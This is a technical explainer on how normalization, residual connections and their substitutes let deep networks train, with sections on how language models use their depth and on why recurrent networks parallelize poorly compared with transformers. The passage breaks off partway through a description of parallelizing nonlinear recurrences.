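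In one recurrent translation network, layer normalization and RMSNorm each roughly halved the number of steps needed for training to converge, and the translations were about equally good. But layer normalization raised the time for 1,000 steps from 399 seconds to 665, while RMSNorm raised it only to 501. Total training time therefore fell by about 17% with layer normalization and 37% with RMSNorm. Across all the models tested, RMSNorm cut running time by 7% to 64% compared with layer normalization. Most of this saving would not appear in a FLOP count, because normalization accounts for few of a network's operations.

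RMSNorm improves on layer normalization almost entirely in efficiency, since Zhang and Sennrich's results give no sign that it makes deeper networks trainable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as standard in modern language models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. It may be slightly less stable. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) points out that activations can vary more from layer to layer when their mean isn't held at zero, and proposes a way to compute exact layer normalization as efficiently as RMSNorm wherever the normalization directly follows a linear layer.

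### The degradation experiment

In late 2015, the Microsoft team that had corrected the starting weights returned to the puzzle of the 30-layer network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They trained image classifiers with 18 and 34 layers, each in a plain version and in a residual version with a residual connection around every pair of layers. All of them used batch normalization and the 2/n starting weights. The residual connections added no parameters and almost no computation. The table gives the error on ImageNet.

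| Layers | Operations per image | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Increasing the depth from 18 to 34 layers made the plain network slightly worse and the residual network almost three percentage points better. The 34-layer plain network also had a higher error on the training images throughout training, so its decline could not be explained by overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A 34-layer network could do at least as well as the 18-layer one on the training images by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. The optimizer didn't find a solution as good as this, even with three times as many steps.

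The effect was much larger on CIFAR-10. Plain networks got steadily worse from 20 layers to 56, and one with 110 layers had an error above 60%. Residual networks improved with depth for much longer:

| Layers in the residual network | Parameters | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
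| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty and misclassified fewer than 0.1% of the training images, but its test error was higher than that of the 110-layer network. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. At that point the amount of data limited useful depth more than the optimizer did.

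On ImageNet, the error of residual networks kept falling up to 152 layers, the greatest depth tried on that dataset, and a combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification competition. At 18 layers, networks with and without residual connections were about equally accurate, and the residual one only learned faster. Residual connections therefore made training more efficient at 18 layers and raised the limit on useful depth at 34 layers and beyond.

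Adding depth also used compute more efficiently than adding width had. A 34-layer residual network matched the 5.7% top-5 error of the widened 22-layer network from earlier that year with 3.6 billion operations per image instead of 53 billion. Batch normalization and other design differences also contributed to this roughly 15-fold saving. Even so, the comparison shows that removing a limit on depth can appear as a large efficiency gain when developers could otherwise improve their networks only by a method that needs more compute.

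### Highway networks, the forerunner

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) described a similar design in *Highway Networks* in May 2015, about seven months before residual networks appeared. A highway layer outputs y = g × F(x) + (1 − g) × x, where F(x) is the layer's ordinary output and the gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input x. When g is near 0, the layer passes x on almost unchanged. With this design they trained networks of hundreds of layers directly, and *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training converged even with 900 layers.

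Kaiming He and colleagues objected that the gates in highway networks need their own parameters and can shut off the path around a layer, whereas the path in a residual network is always open. They also noted that highway networks had not become more accurate at depths beyond 100 layers. On the available evidence, highway networks removed the limit on trainable depth, and residual networks were the first to show that so much depth was useful.

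### Why adding the input preserves the gradient

Suppose for simplicity that the signal is a single number. The derivative of a plain layer, y = F(x), is F′(x), and that of a residual layer, y = x + F(x), is 1 + F′(x). If F′ is a in one layer and b in the next, two plain layers multiply the gradient by ab, while two residual layers multiply it by

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab.

Each term corresponds to one route the gradient can take, through both layers (ab), through one of them (a or b), or around both (1). The product contains the 1 however many layers there are. If F′ is 0.01 in each of 100 layers, the plain network multiplies the gradient by 10^−200 and the residual network by 1.01^100, or about 2.7. When signals consist of many numbers, the derivatives are matrices and the identity matrix replaces the 1.

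The 2015 design applied a ReLU after each addition, so its path was not fully clear. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) analysed networks with a clear path, in which signals and gradients can pass directly between any two blocks of layers. Even with a clear path, the gradient can explode. If F′ is 0.1 in every layer, the gradient grows by a factor of 1.1^100 over 100 layers, the same 14,000 as in the first table. Each layer's contribution therefore has to stay small. Normalization helps to ensure this, and careful starting weights can also achieve it.

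This calculation shows how very deep networks can train, but it may not explain the 34-layer result. He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients caused that result, because batch normalization kept the gradients of their plain networks at a healthy size. They suggested instead that when a layer should change its input only slightly, learning an F close to zero is easier than learning to reproduce the input from scratch. They found that layers generally produced smaller outputs in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, and they left the cause of the degradation for future study.

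### Where to put normalization in a transformer

A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, each with a residual connection and a normalization step. The original transformer of 2017 normalized after the addition, and many later ones normalize inside the branch:

- After the addition (post-norm): y = Norm(x + F(x))
- Inside the branch (pre-norm): y = x + F(Norm(x))

With post-norm, the signal that bypasses F still passes through a normalization step at every layer. With pre-norm, the bypass path is clear from the first layer to the last, and one final normalization follows before the prediction.

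Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, derived how this affects the gradients at the start of training. A normalization step divides the gradient by the size of the step's input. That size is the same at any depth with post-norm, but it grows with pre-norm because each layer adds its output to a running sum, whose squared size is roughly proportional to the number of layers, L. This gives upper bounds on the gradient in the last layer of order d√(ln d) with post-norm and d√(ln d / L) with pre-norm, where d is the width of the model. The proof relies on simplifications, such as attention that weights all positions equally, but measurements on ordinary transformers agreed with it. As the models grew from 6 layers to 14, the gradient in the last layer stayed at about 1.6 with post-norm and fell with pre-norm.

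Large gradients near the output make a high learning rate risky at the start, so developers of post-norm transformers used warm-up, raising the learning rate from near zero over the first few thousand steps. In a test on German-to-English translation, a post-norm transformer scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, with warm-up and 8.45 without it. A pre-norm transformer also reached about 34 without warm-up, and after 9 passes through the data it was nearly as good as the post-norm model after 15. For the language model BERT, Xiong and colleagues report that the pre-norm version needed about 500,000 updates, compared with 700,000 for post-norm. They trained the pre-norm version at three times the learning rate, at which the post-norm version diverged.

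All these comparisons are between models of the same depth, so they directly show only that pre-norm models train faster and need less tuning. The evidence that pre-norm raises the limit on depth is less direct. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues in which pre-norm did better than post-norm as the number of layers increased. Xiong and colleagues' own analysis also suggests a higher limit, because post-norm gradients tend to shrink towards the early layers while pre-norm gradients stay about the same size across layers.

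Pre-norm also has a drawback in very deep networks. By Xiong and colleagues' formulas, at the start of training the squared size of the running sum after 100 layers is between 51d and 151d, and each further layer adds only 0.5d to 1.5d. The next layer's output is therefore only about a tenth of the size of the sum it joins, whereas the first layer's is about as large as its input. Unless training makes the later layers' outputs grow along with the sum, each extra layer changes the result less than the one before it, so adding depth brings diminishing returns even though the gradient still reaches every layer.

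## Were residual connections and normalization necessary, or only the cheapest route to depth?

Since 2018, researchers have trained deep networks without normalization, without residual connections, and without either. They have found substitutes for normalization that cause little or no loss of accuracy or training speed, but removing residual connections has caused a larger loss of one or the other.

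### Plain networks with 10,000 layers

The 2010 and 2015 methods for setting starting weights keep the average size of the signal constant from layer to layer. But a layer can do this while stretching some patterns and shrinking others, and these differences compound over thousands of layers. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues prevented this by making each layer start as an orthogonal transformation, which preserves the length of every input. They also concentrated each convolutional filter's starting weights at its centre, because differences between parts of an image otherwise faded with depth.

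With orthogonal initial weights, networks of 10,000 layers reached 99% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82% on CIFAR-10, without residual connections or normalization. They needed about as many passes through the data as networks of 1,250 layers. Ordinary random initial weights did much worse, even with a well-chosen variance. A 4,000-layer network initialized this way was still below 60% on the digits after 90,000 steps, while one with orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

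Careful starting weights had removed the limit on trainable depth, but the extra depth brought no benefit. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. Their networks shrank each image early on to save compute, which lowered accuracy. A 50-layer network that skipped this step reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the 110-layer residual network of 2015. They concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably produce better models as well as making training easier.

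### Residual networks without normalization

Residual connections alone don't keep the signal at a steady size. With the weight initialization used in 2015, the output of a branch F(x) has about the same variance as its input x, so adding the two doubles the variance. A 110-layer residual network has 54 branches, so the variance would grow by a factor of 2^54, or about 1.8 × 10^16. Normalization inside each branch prevents this by keeping the branch's output at a fixed size, however large the sum has become.

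*Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) instead prevented the growth with smaller starting weights. In a network with L branches of two layers each, Fixup divides the first layer's starting weights by √L and sets the second layer's to zero. Every branch then starts by outputting zero, and a training step changes the network's output by about the same amount however deep the network is. Fixup also adds a few trainable multipliers and offsets.

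After one pass through CIFAR-10, networks with Fixup were as accurate as batch-normalized ones at depths of up to 10,000 layers. One pass is weak evidence about final accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues also trained 50-layer networks fully on ImageNet. The error was 27.6% with Fixup and 23.6% with batch normalization. The Fixup network fitted the training images better, so its problem was overfitting. With Mixup, which reduces overfitting by training on blends of pairs of images, the errors fell to 24.0% for Fixup and 23.3% for batch normalization. Batch normalization had therefore been reducing overfitting as well as helping the optimizer, so a substitute had to do both.

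Two years later, a network without normalization set a record on ImageNet, with 86.5% accuracy. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, kept residual connections, scaled down the branches and added strong measures against overfitting. They also limited the gradient of each unit in proportion to the size of its weights, which let them train with large batches. The same networks with batch normalization were slightly less accurate and took 20% to 40% longer to train. Two of the largest became unstable with batch normalization, perhaps because they needed low-precision arithmetic to fit in memory.

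Transformers can also do without normalization. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues noticed that layer normalization leaves most values in proportion but squashes extreme ones, much as tanh does. They replaced each normalization step with tanh(αx), where α is a learned number, followed by the usual learned scale and offset. They trained language models of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The final loss was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm in the two smaller models and the same in the two larger ones. The largest run took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, so these results provide much stronger evidence about scale than the earlier experiments do. In a speed test of the 7-billion-parameter model, the replacement cut training time by 8%.

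The replacement still does part of what normalization does. During training, α stayed close to the inverse of the activations' standard deviation, the factor that normalization would have applied. When Zhu and colleagues removed tanh and kept only α, their image classifiers diverged. Networks therefore seem to need some way to keep activations in range, but they can do so without measuring them at each step. The December 2025 abstract of *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* reports a similar function that did better than layer normalization, RMSNorm and tanh on images, speech and DNA.

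The substitutes are less general than normalization. On one vision transformer, Zhu and colleagues measured 77.2% accuracy with Fixup and 82.3% with layer normalization. Their own substitute did not work well in place of batch normalization in older convolutional networks.

### Transformers without residual connections

Attention also makes positions more alike with each layer in deep networks without residual connections, because it averages over them. Suppose that at each layer the second token takes 30% of its new value from the first token and 70% from itself, while the first token stays the same. The difference between them shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per layer, and after 36 layers about three millionths is left. A residual connection counters this by adding each position's own value back.

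*Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that a standard 36-layer transformer doesn't train without residual connections, even with layer normalization. Its loss stopped falling at about 7.5. The paper's method, E-SPA, changes the attention operation and its starting weights so that positions remain distinct through all the layers, with nearby positions more alike than distant ones. With E-SPA, a 32-layer transformer without residual connections or normalization needed about five times as many training steps to match the loss of a standard one.

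Deeper networks of this kind also improved with enough training. After 100,000 steps, the training loss was 3.12 with 36 layers and 3.25 with 72. After a million steps, the 72-layer network had the lower loss, 2.11 compared with 2.20. A 108-layer network reached 2.21 and was still catching up. When He, Martens and colleagues restored weighted residual connections but left out normalization, their transformer trained as fast as the standard one.

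| Substitute | What it replaces | Greatest depth tested | Result compared with the standard network | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal starting weights | Both | 10,000 layers | Less accurate on CIFAR-10 | No run matched the standard accuracy |
| Fixup | Normalization | 10,000 layers, for one pass | 0.7 points more error on ImageNet at 50 layers | About the same |
| Scaled branches and limited gradients | Normalization | 84 residual blocks | Slightly more accurate | Lower; batch normalization adds 20–40% |
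| Tanh with a learned scale | Normalization | 80 layers | Same loss at 70 billion parameters | About 8% less time at 7 billion parameters |
| E-SPA | Both | 108 layers | Same loss at 32 layers | About 5 times as many steps |

### Necessary compared with which alternatives?

If a transformer without residual connections needs five times the training, residual connections are an efficiency multiplier of about 5 relative to E-SPA. But E-SPA did not exist in 2015. The known alternatives then were plain networks, which got worse with depth, and highway networks, which trained at great depth without becoming more accurate. Residual connections were an enabling contribution relative to those alternatives, so which description is correct depends on the date of the comparison.

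An invention's gain over the best known alternative can shrink over time but rarely grows, because researchers keep finding alternatives and rarely lose any. An invention can therefore begin as an enabling contribution and later become an efficiency multiplier. For a new language model of the kind Zhu and colleagues tested, normalization now has a multiplier close to 1, which means almost no gain over its best substitute.

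Whether hindsight should count depends on the question, but it clearly should for a developer choosing a design today or a theorist asking what deep networks require. The substitutes for residual connections and normalization show that signals must keep their size and remain distinct as they pass through a network, and that more than one technique can ensure this.

Hindsight is a misleading guide to what the original inventions made possible, because most of the substitutes came from studying those inventions. Brock and colleagues listed four benefits of batch normalization and looked for another way to obtain each. Zhu and colleagues found their function by plotting what layer normalization does. Without the originals, researchers would have had less idea what to imitate and less reason to believe that depth was worth pursuing. But work on orthogonal starting weights goes back to 2013, before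 residual networks, and it might have led to very deep networks anyway. The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that those networks would have been less accurate.

The factor of 5 is also uncertain. It comes from small transformers at a single scale and may differ in large ones. It may also depend on the optimizer, because more elaborate optimizers closed a similar gap in earlier studies of convolutional networks. The 70-billion-parameter test kept residual connections, so the case that large language models can do without them is much weaker than the case that they can do without normalization.

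### How much depth language models use

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined the 80-layer language model Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream, the running sum to which all the layers add. This relative size dropped sharply around the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers.

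They also skipped one layer at a time while the model processed ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed, including at later tokens. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens, but it changed the prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an early layer did. The second half therefore mainly adjusts the current prediction rather than producing intermediate results that other layers build on.

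If models used depth to build one step of reasoning on another, they should use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in questions with more steps or in harder mathematics. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal values of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. These measures are indirect, and the study analyzed few individual examples.

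*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar under-use in Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. Yet when Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models and controlled for other differences in scale, deeper models still generally performed better. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. It reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. If so, extra layers help language models for a different reason than the one that originally made depth attractive.

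### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, most networks have had only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach a commanded goal, using networks of up to 1,024 layers with residual connections and layer normalization. They measured how much of each trial the robot spent near its goal.

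Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied this score by 2 to 5 in robotic-arm tasks, by over 20 in long mazes and by over 50 in some humanoid tasks. The largest ratios partly reflect how badly the shallow networks did, but the behaviour changed too. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked upright, and in a harder maze a 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall. Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. Depth also helped more than width. A network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 2,048.

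Earlier researchers in this field had used residual connections and still gained little from depth. Wang and colleagues combined them with a training objective that compares states with goals, and with fast simulators that supplied far more data. Residual connections thus made depth usable here only together with other changes. The experiments also make it unlikely that deep residual networks must waste their later layers.

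### Why later layers contribute less

In language models, part of the cause is that the residual stream grows under pre-norm. If the layers' outputs are independent and equally long, the stream's length grows as √L, where L is the number of layers, so a new layer's output has to grow at the same rate to keep its influence (*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer*, 2025). The stream grows faster when layers add similar vectors, and its length is proportional to L if the vectors all point the same way.

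Later layers could keep their influence by producing larger outputs. But Csordás and colleagues point out that this requires larger weights, which most training runs discourage through weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. Larger outputs would also make the stream grow exponentially with depth. If every layer's output is 30% as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the stream's length grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.3²), or about 1.044, at each layer. That is 74-fold growth over 100 layers and about 30-million-fold over 400.

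Sun and colleagues named the weakness of late layers "the curse of depth" in 2025. According to *Void in Language Models* (2025), they attributed it to pre-norm, under which the variance of the residual stream can grow exponentially and late layers pass their input through almost unchanged. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) isolated the effect of depth by training models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. The stream's variance grew with depth, and individual layers in the deeper models were less useful and more redundant.

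Sun and colleagues' remedy multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l, so that later layers add less to the residual stream. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this remedy did not discernibly improve how models use their depth. It found better use of depth in models that started with few layers and gained more during training.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested how deep transformers can usefully be with each kind of normalization, tuning the learning rate separately for every method and depth. Post-norm training diverged at 192 layers and above. Sun and colleagues' remedy got worse beyond 96 layers, while pre-norm stopped improving after 256 and was worse at 512. DeepNet, an earlier design for very deep transformers, improved with each increase in depth. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream, had the lowest loss at every depth. Ordinary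 pre-norm transformers therefore have a limit on useful depth, but in this test it was well above the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with n parallel ones. If X holds the n streams, a layer computes

X_next = H × X + b × F(a × X).

The n numbers in a combine the streams into one input for the layer, and the n numbers in b distribute its output among them. H is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams. An ordinary residual connection is the case with one stream and a, b and H all equal to 1. Since F still processes an input of the usual width, the model can carry more information between layers without adding much computation to each layer.

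But the bypass path now multiplies the signal by a matrix H at every layer, so signals can again explode or fade, as in a plain network. *mHC* (2025), which introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections, reports that this made training unstable and limited the size of models that could use the design. Its method requires every entry of H to be zero or more, and every row and column to add up to 1. Such a matrix never enlarges the signal, and *TBP-mHC* (2026) notes that the product of any number of them has the same property. To obtain H, the method repeatedly rescales the rows and then the columns, but it stops after 20 rounds, so the sums are only approximately 1.

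*mHC* reports stable large-scale training, better scaling than unconstrained hyper-connections and negligible extra computation. DeepSeek uses the method in its V4 model, according to *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026). The constraint was an enabling contribution for hyper-connections, which broke down at scale without it. Ordinary residual connections already trained stably in large models, so the evidence so far supports only an efficiency gain over them. The constraint applies only to the mixing of the streams. Every layer still adds its output to them, so they can keep growing with depth.

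### Attention over earlier layers

Attention residuals address that growth directly. Instead of giving a layer the sum of all earlier outputs, they give it a weighted average. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, the input to layer l is

α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁,

where v₀ is the token's initial representation and the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers. Each layer has a learned query, and the weights depend on how well each earlier output, after normalization, matches it. They are positive and add up to 1, so the average is never longer than the longest vector in it, and a late layer can draw heavily on one early output if that is useful.

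The full version gives each layer the most flexibility in selecting from earlier outputs, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes, but it has to store all of those outputs. In a simple implementation, this triples the memory needed for values saved during training, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Another version uses less memory by grouping layers into blocks, adding up the outputs within each block and attending to the block totals. The AliceAI model uses this version, with four transformer layers in each block.

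*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) applies attention to the change each layer makes instead of the accumulated state. In models of 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters, the method outperformed both ordinary residual connections and earlier attention residuals. It lowered perplexity (e raised to the loss) by 1.7% to 8.2%, which corresponds to a loss reduction of 0.017 to 0.086. If the scaling exponent is 0.1 and the part of the loss above E is 0.5, this is equivalent to using about 1.4 to 6.6 times the compute.

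These results are consistent with an efficiency multiplier, but a method that prevents the residual stream from growing might matter more in networks too deep for pre-norm. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares ordinary residual connections, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, attention residuals and a combination of the last two at four model sizes. It calculates how much compute each method saves at equal loss, averaged over the four sizes. This average is useful for choosing a design at those sizes, but it doesn't show whether the saving grows with scale.

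## Why could recurrent networks not use large parallel computers, and what did transformers change?

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM read a text one token at a time, so even a shallow one could need thousands of consecutive steps to process one training example. Adding chips sped up training only until each step was as short as the hardware allowed.

### One step for every token

A recurrent network summarises the text it has read so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At token t it computes

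h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t),

where x_t is the current token, h_(t−1) is the previous hidden state and F is a function with learned parameters, the same at every step. Written out in full, the third state is F(F(F(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3), and the computer has to work from the inside out. A sequence of 2,000 tokens therefore takes 2,000 steps in a row. Training then needs another 2,000 in the opposite direction, to carry the gradient from the last token back to the first.

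In a transformer, each layer computes its queries, keys and values from the output of the layer below, which is available for all positions at once. The computer can therefore process all 2,000 positions together, and the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the length of the text. This works in training because the text already contains every token. When generating new text, a transformer has to produce one token at a time, like a recurrent network.

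*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) compares several kinds of layer. In the table, n is the sequence length, d is the layer width, k is the number of neighbouring positions a convolutional layer combines, and r is the number of neighbours that restricted self-attention covers. The entries give rates of growth, without constant factors.

| Layer | Total operations | Operations in a row | Longest path between two positions |
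|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | Constant | Constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | Constant | log_k(n) |
| Restricted self-attention | r × n × d | Constant | n/r |

Self-attention can run more of its operations at the same time than a recurrent layer can, but it doesn't always need fewer of them. With n = 2,000 and d = 1,000, the formulas give 4 billion operations for self-attention and 2 billion for the recurrent layer.

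The last column concerns a separate problem, which a faster computer would not solve. In a recurrent network, the gradient passes through every step between two tokens, so it can fade or explode, just as it can across the layers of a deep network. The LSTM's gates reduce this problem, while self-attention shortens the path by connecting any two positions directly.

### Training time on one chip and on many

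Suppose a chip needs 1 microsecond of arithmetic per token, and no operation takes less than 50 microseconds, however little arithmetic it involves. Each update of the parameters uses a batch of 500 sequences of 2,000 tokens, or a million tokens. The recurrent network needs 2,000 operations in a row and the transformer needs 20. Ignoring the time that chips spend exchanging data, one update takes:

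| Chips | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 500 | 0.1 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

Both networks can process the sequences in a batch in parallel by dividing them among chips. With 10 chips, each chip has 50 sequences, so every step of the recurrent network contains 50 microseconds of arithmetic. With 500 chips, each has one sequence. A recurrent step then contains 1 microsecond of arithmetic but still takes 50 microseconds, so the chip is idle 98% of the time. The transformer can also process the tokens within a sequence in parallel, so a chip with one sequence has 2,000 tokens to work on at once. A run of a million updates would take either network 11.6 days on one chip. With 500 chips, it would take the recurrent network 28 hours and the transformer 33 minutes.

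*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of several causes of the minimum time per step, which affects graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use for training. A GPU divides a large matrix multiplication among many small processors. The next recurrent step needs results from all of them, so at every step they have to write their results to the chip's main memory and read them back.

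### Why larger batches help only up to a point

A developer could keep 100 chips busy with the recurrent network by using 5,000 sequences per update instead of 500. But the gradient of a batch is an average over its examples, and its random error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Once the average is accurate enough, more examples barely change the update. A common approximation for the number of updates needed to reach a given loss is

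S = S_min × (1 + B*/B),

where B is the batch size, S_min is the number of updates needed with a perfectly accurate gradient, and B* is the batch size at which training needs twice that many.

If B* is 500 sequences, a batch of 500 needs 2 × S_min updates and a batch of 5,000 needs 1.1 × S_min. With ten times as many chips for the larger batch, each update still takes 0.1 seconds, so training takes 45% less time but uses 5.5 times the compute. Even larger batches could not cut the training time to less than half that of the 500-sequence batch.

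Memory also limits the batch size, because training has to store intermediate results for the backward pass. Vaswani and colleagues considered this most serious for long sequences, because fewer fit in memory. Small batches also waste arithmetic. According to Mishra and colleagues, one fast method for recurrent networks pads smaller batches to 16 sequences to suit the GPU's matrix hardware. A GPU with room for only four sequences therefore wastes 75% of the arithmetic in the recurrence.

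Making a recurrent network larger adds arithmetic to each step, so the network can still use more compute. However, the steps have to run in order, and chips that share a step have to exchange results at every token. This mainly limits how quickly a run can use compute, not how much it could use with unlimited time.

### Large LSTM systems before 2018

Despite this limit, Google trained a large recurrent translation system on 96 GPUs. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) used eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation. They found that plain stacks of LSTMs worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight, so they added residual connections.

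Each layer ran on its own GPU, so the second layer could process the first token while the first layer processed the second token, and so on up the stack. With eight layers, a 50-token sentence takes 57 rounds instead of 400 steps, a sevenfold speedup from eight GPUs. Twelve copies of the model trained on different sentences and updated a shared set of parameters. Training on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences took about six days.

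This arrangement restricted the design because a layer that reads in both directions has to finish the whole sentence before the next layer can start. Wu and colleagues therefore used one only at the bottom of the stack. If every encoder layer had read both ways, they could have used only two GPUs in parallel. The number of GPUs per copy of the model also depended on the number of layers, and the number of rounds still grew with the length of the sentence.

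The next year, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, placed a mixture of experts between two LSTM layers. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters in its experts, although results were best at 68 billion, and they expected to reach a trillion with more hardware. The parameter count was enormous for its time, but the compute was not, because each word used only about 8 million multiply-adds in the forward pass. By the usual formula, training on 100 billion words took about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, leaving out the output layer.

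Much of this model's growth was also outside the recurrence. Once the first LSTM layer had finished a sequence, the experts could process all of its positions as one large batch. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that putting experts inside the recurrence would make the model more powerful, but the positions could then no longer be batched together, because each expert's input would depend on the previous step.

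These systems used their chips reasonably well. On a smaller set of news text, LSTMs without experts reached 25% to 30% of the GPUs' theoretical peak speed, and the best model with experts reached 36%. But the training data consisted of separate sentences, as in Google's translation system, so the recurrence usually ran for dozens of steps, not thousands. The two projects show that LSTMs could use dozens of GPUs on short sequences, but they are weak evidence about long documents or thousands of chips.

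The first transformers used fewer chips than either system. Vaswani and colleagues trained them on one machine with eight newer GPUs. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one 3.5 days. On English-to-French translation, the larger model scored 41.8 BLEU, compared with 39.9 for Google's system and 40.6 for the LSTM with experts. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that Google's system had used about six times as much compute, or 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The transformer's early success therefore didn't depend on a larger computer, though its design later made much larger ones useful.

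### Convolutional networks came first

Before the transformer, ByteNet and ConvS2S processed all positions of a text in parallel. They used convolutional layers, which compute each position from its neighbours in the layer below. ConvS2S scored 40.5 on the same English-to-French test, slightly better than Google's recurrent system.

Convolutional networks need several layers to connect distant words. If each layer combines three adjacent positions, information travels only one position to either side per layer, so covering a window of about 2,000 tokens takes 1,000 layers. ByteNet reduced the number of layers by spacing out the positions each layer combined, with wider spacing in higher layers. If the spacing triples at each layer, seven layers cover 3^7, or 2,187, positions. Self-attention connects all positions in a single layer.

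Parallel training was thus possible without the transformer. The transformer combined it with a direct path between any two positions, but the amount of arithmetic grows with the square of the sequence length.

### How a scan computes a linear recurrence in parallel

Vaswani and colleagues wrote that the "inherently sequential nature" of recurrent models ruled out parallel work within a training example. This is not true of every recurrence. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, explains how a method called the parallel scan computes a linear one. Suppose each step has the form

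h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + b_t,

where a_t and b_t may depend on the current token but not on the state. Taking step i and then step j gives

a_j × (a_i × h + b_i) + b_j = (a_j × a_i) × h + (a_j × b_i + b_j).

Combining two neighbouring steps gives a result with the same form as a single step, so the computer can combine steps before it has computed the state they start from.

For example, let every a be 0.5, let the four values of b be 4, 2, 6 and 8, and start from h_0 = 0. One step at a time, the states are 4, 4, 8 and 12. With a scan:

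1. In the first round, one processor combines steps 1 and 2 into 0.25h + 4. At the same time, another combines steps 3 and 4 into 0.25h + 11.
2. In the second round, one processor combines both results into 0.0625h + 12. Another combines the first result with step 3 to get 0.125h + 8.

With h set to 0, step 1 gives a state of 4 directly, and the states after steps 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 8 and 12. These four steps took two rounds, and 2,000 steps would take 11. A version that does less total arithmetic takes about twice as many rounds.

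The state of a real network is a list of numbers, so a_t is a matrix. If the state has 1,000 numbers, applying a full matrix to it takes a million multiplications, but combining two full matrices takes a billion. Many designs therefore use diagonal matrices, which change each number in the state separately and take only 1,000 multiplications to apply or combine. Mamba, one of the best-known modern recurrent networks, uses diagonal matrices. The recurrence within each layer is linear, but nonlinear functions between the layers let the whole network compute nonlinear functions of the text.

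### How Newton's method handles nonlinear recurrences

The scan doesn't work directly for an LSTM, because combining two nonlinear steps generally gives a more complicated function. If each step squares the state, two steps raise it to the fourth power and ten raise it to the 1,024th. In 2023, Lim and colleagues, with a method called DEER, and Danieli and colleagues, with DeepPCR, got around this by turning one nonlinear recurrence into a series of linear ones:

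1. Guess all the states at once.
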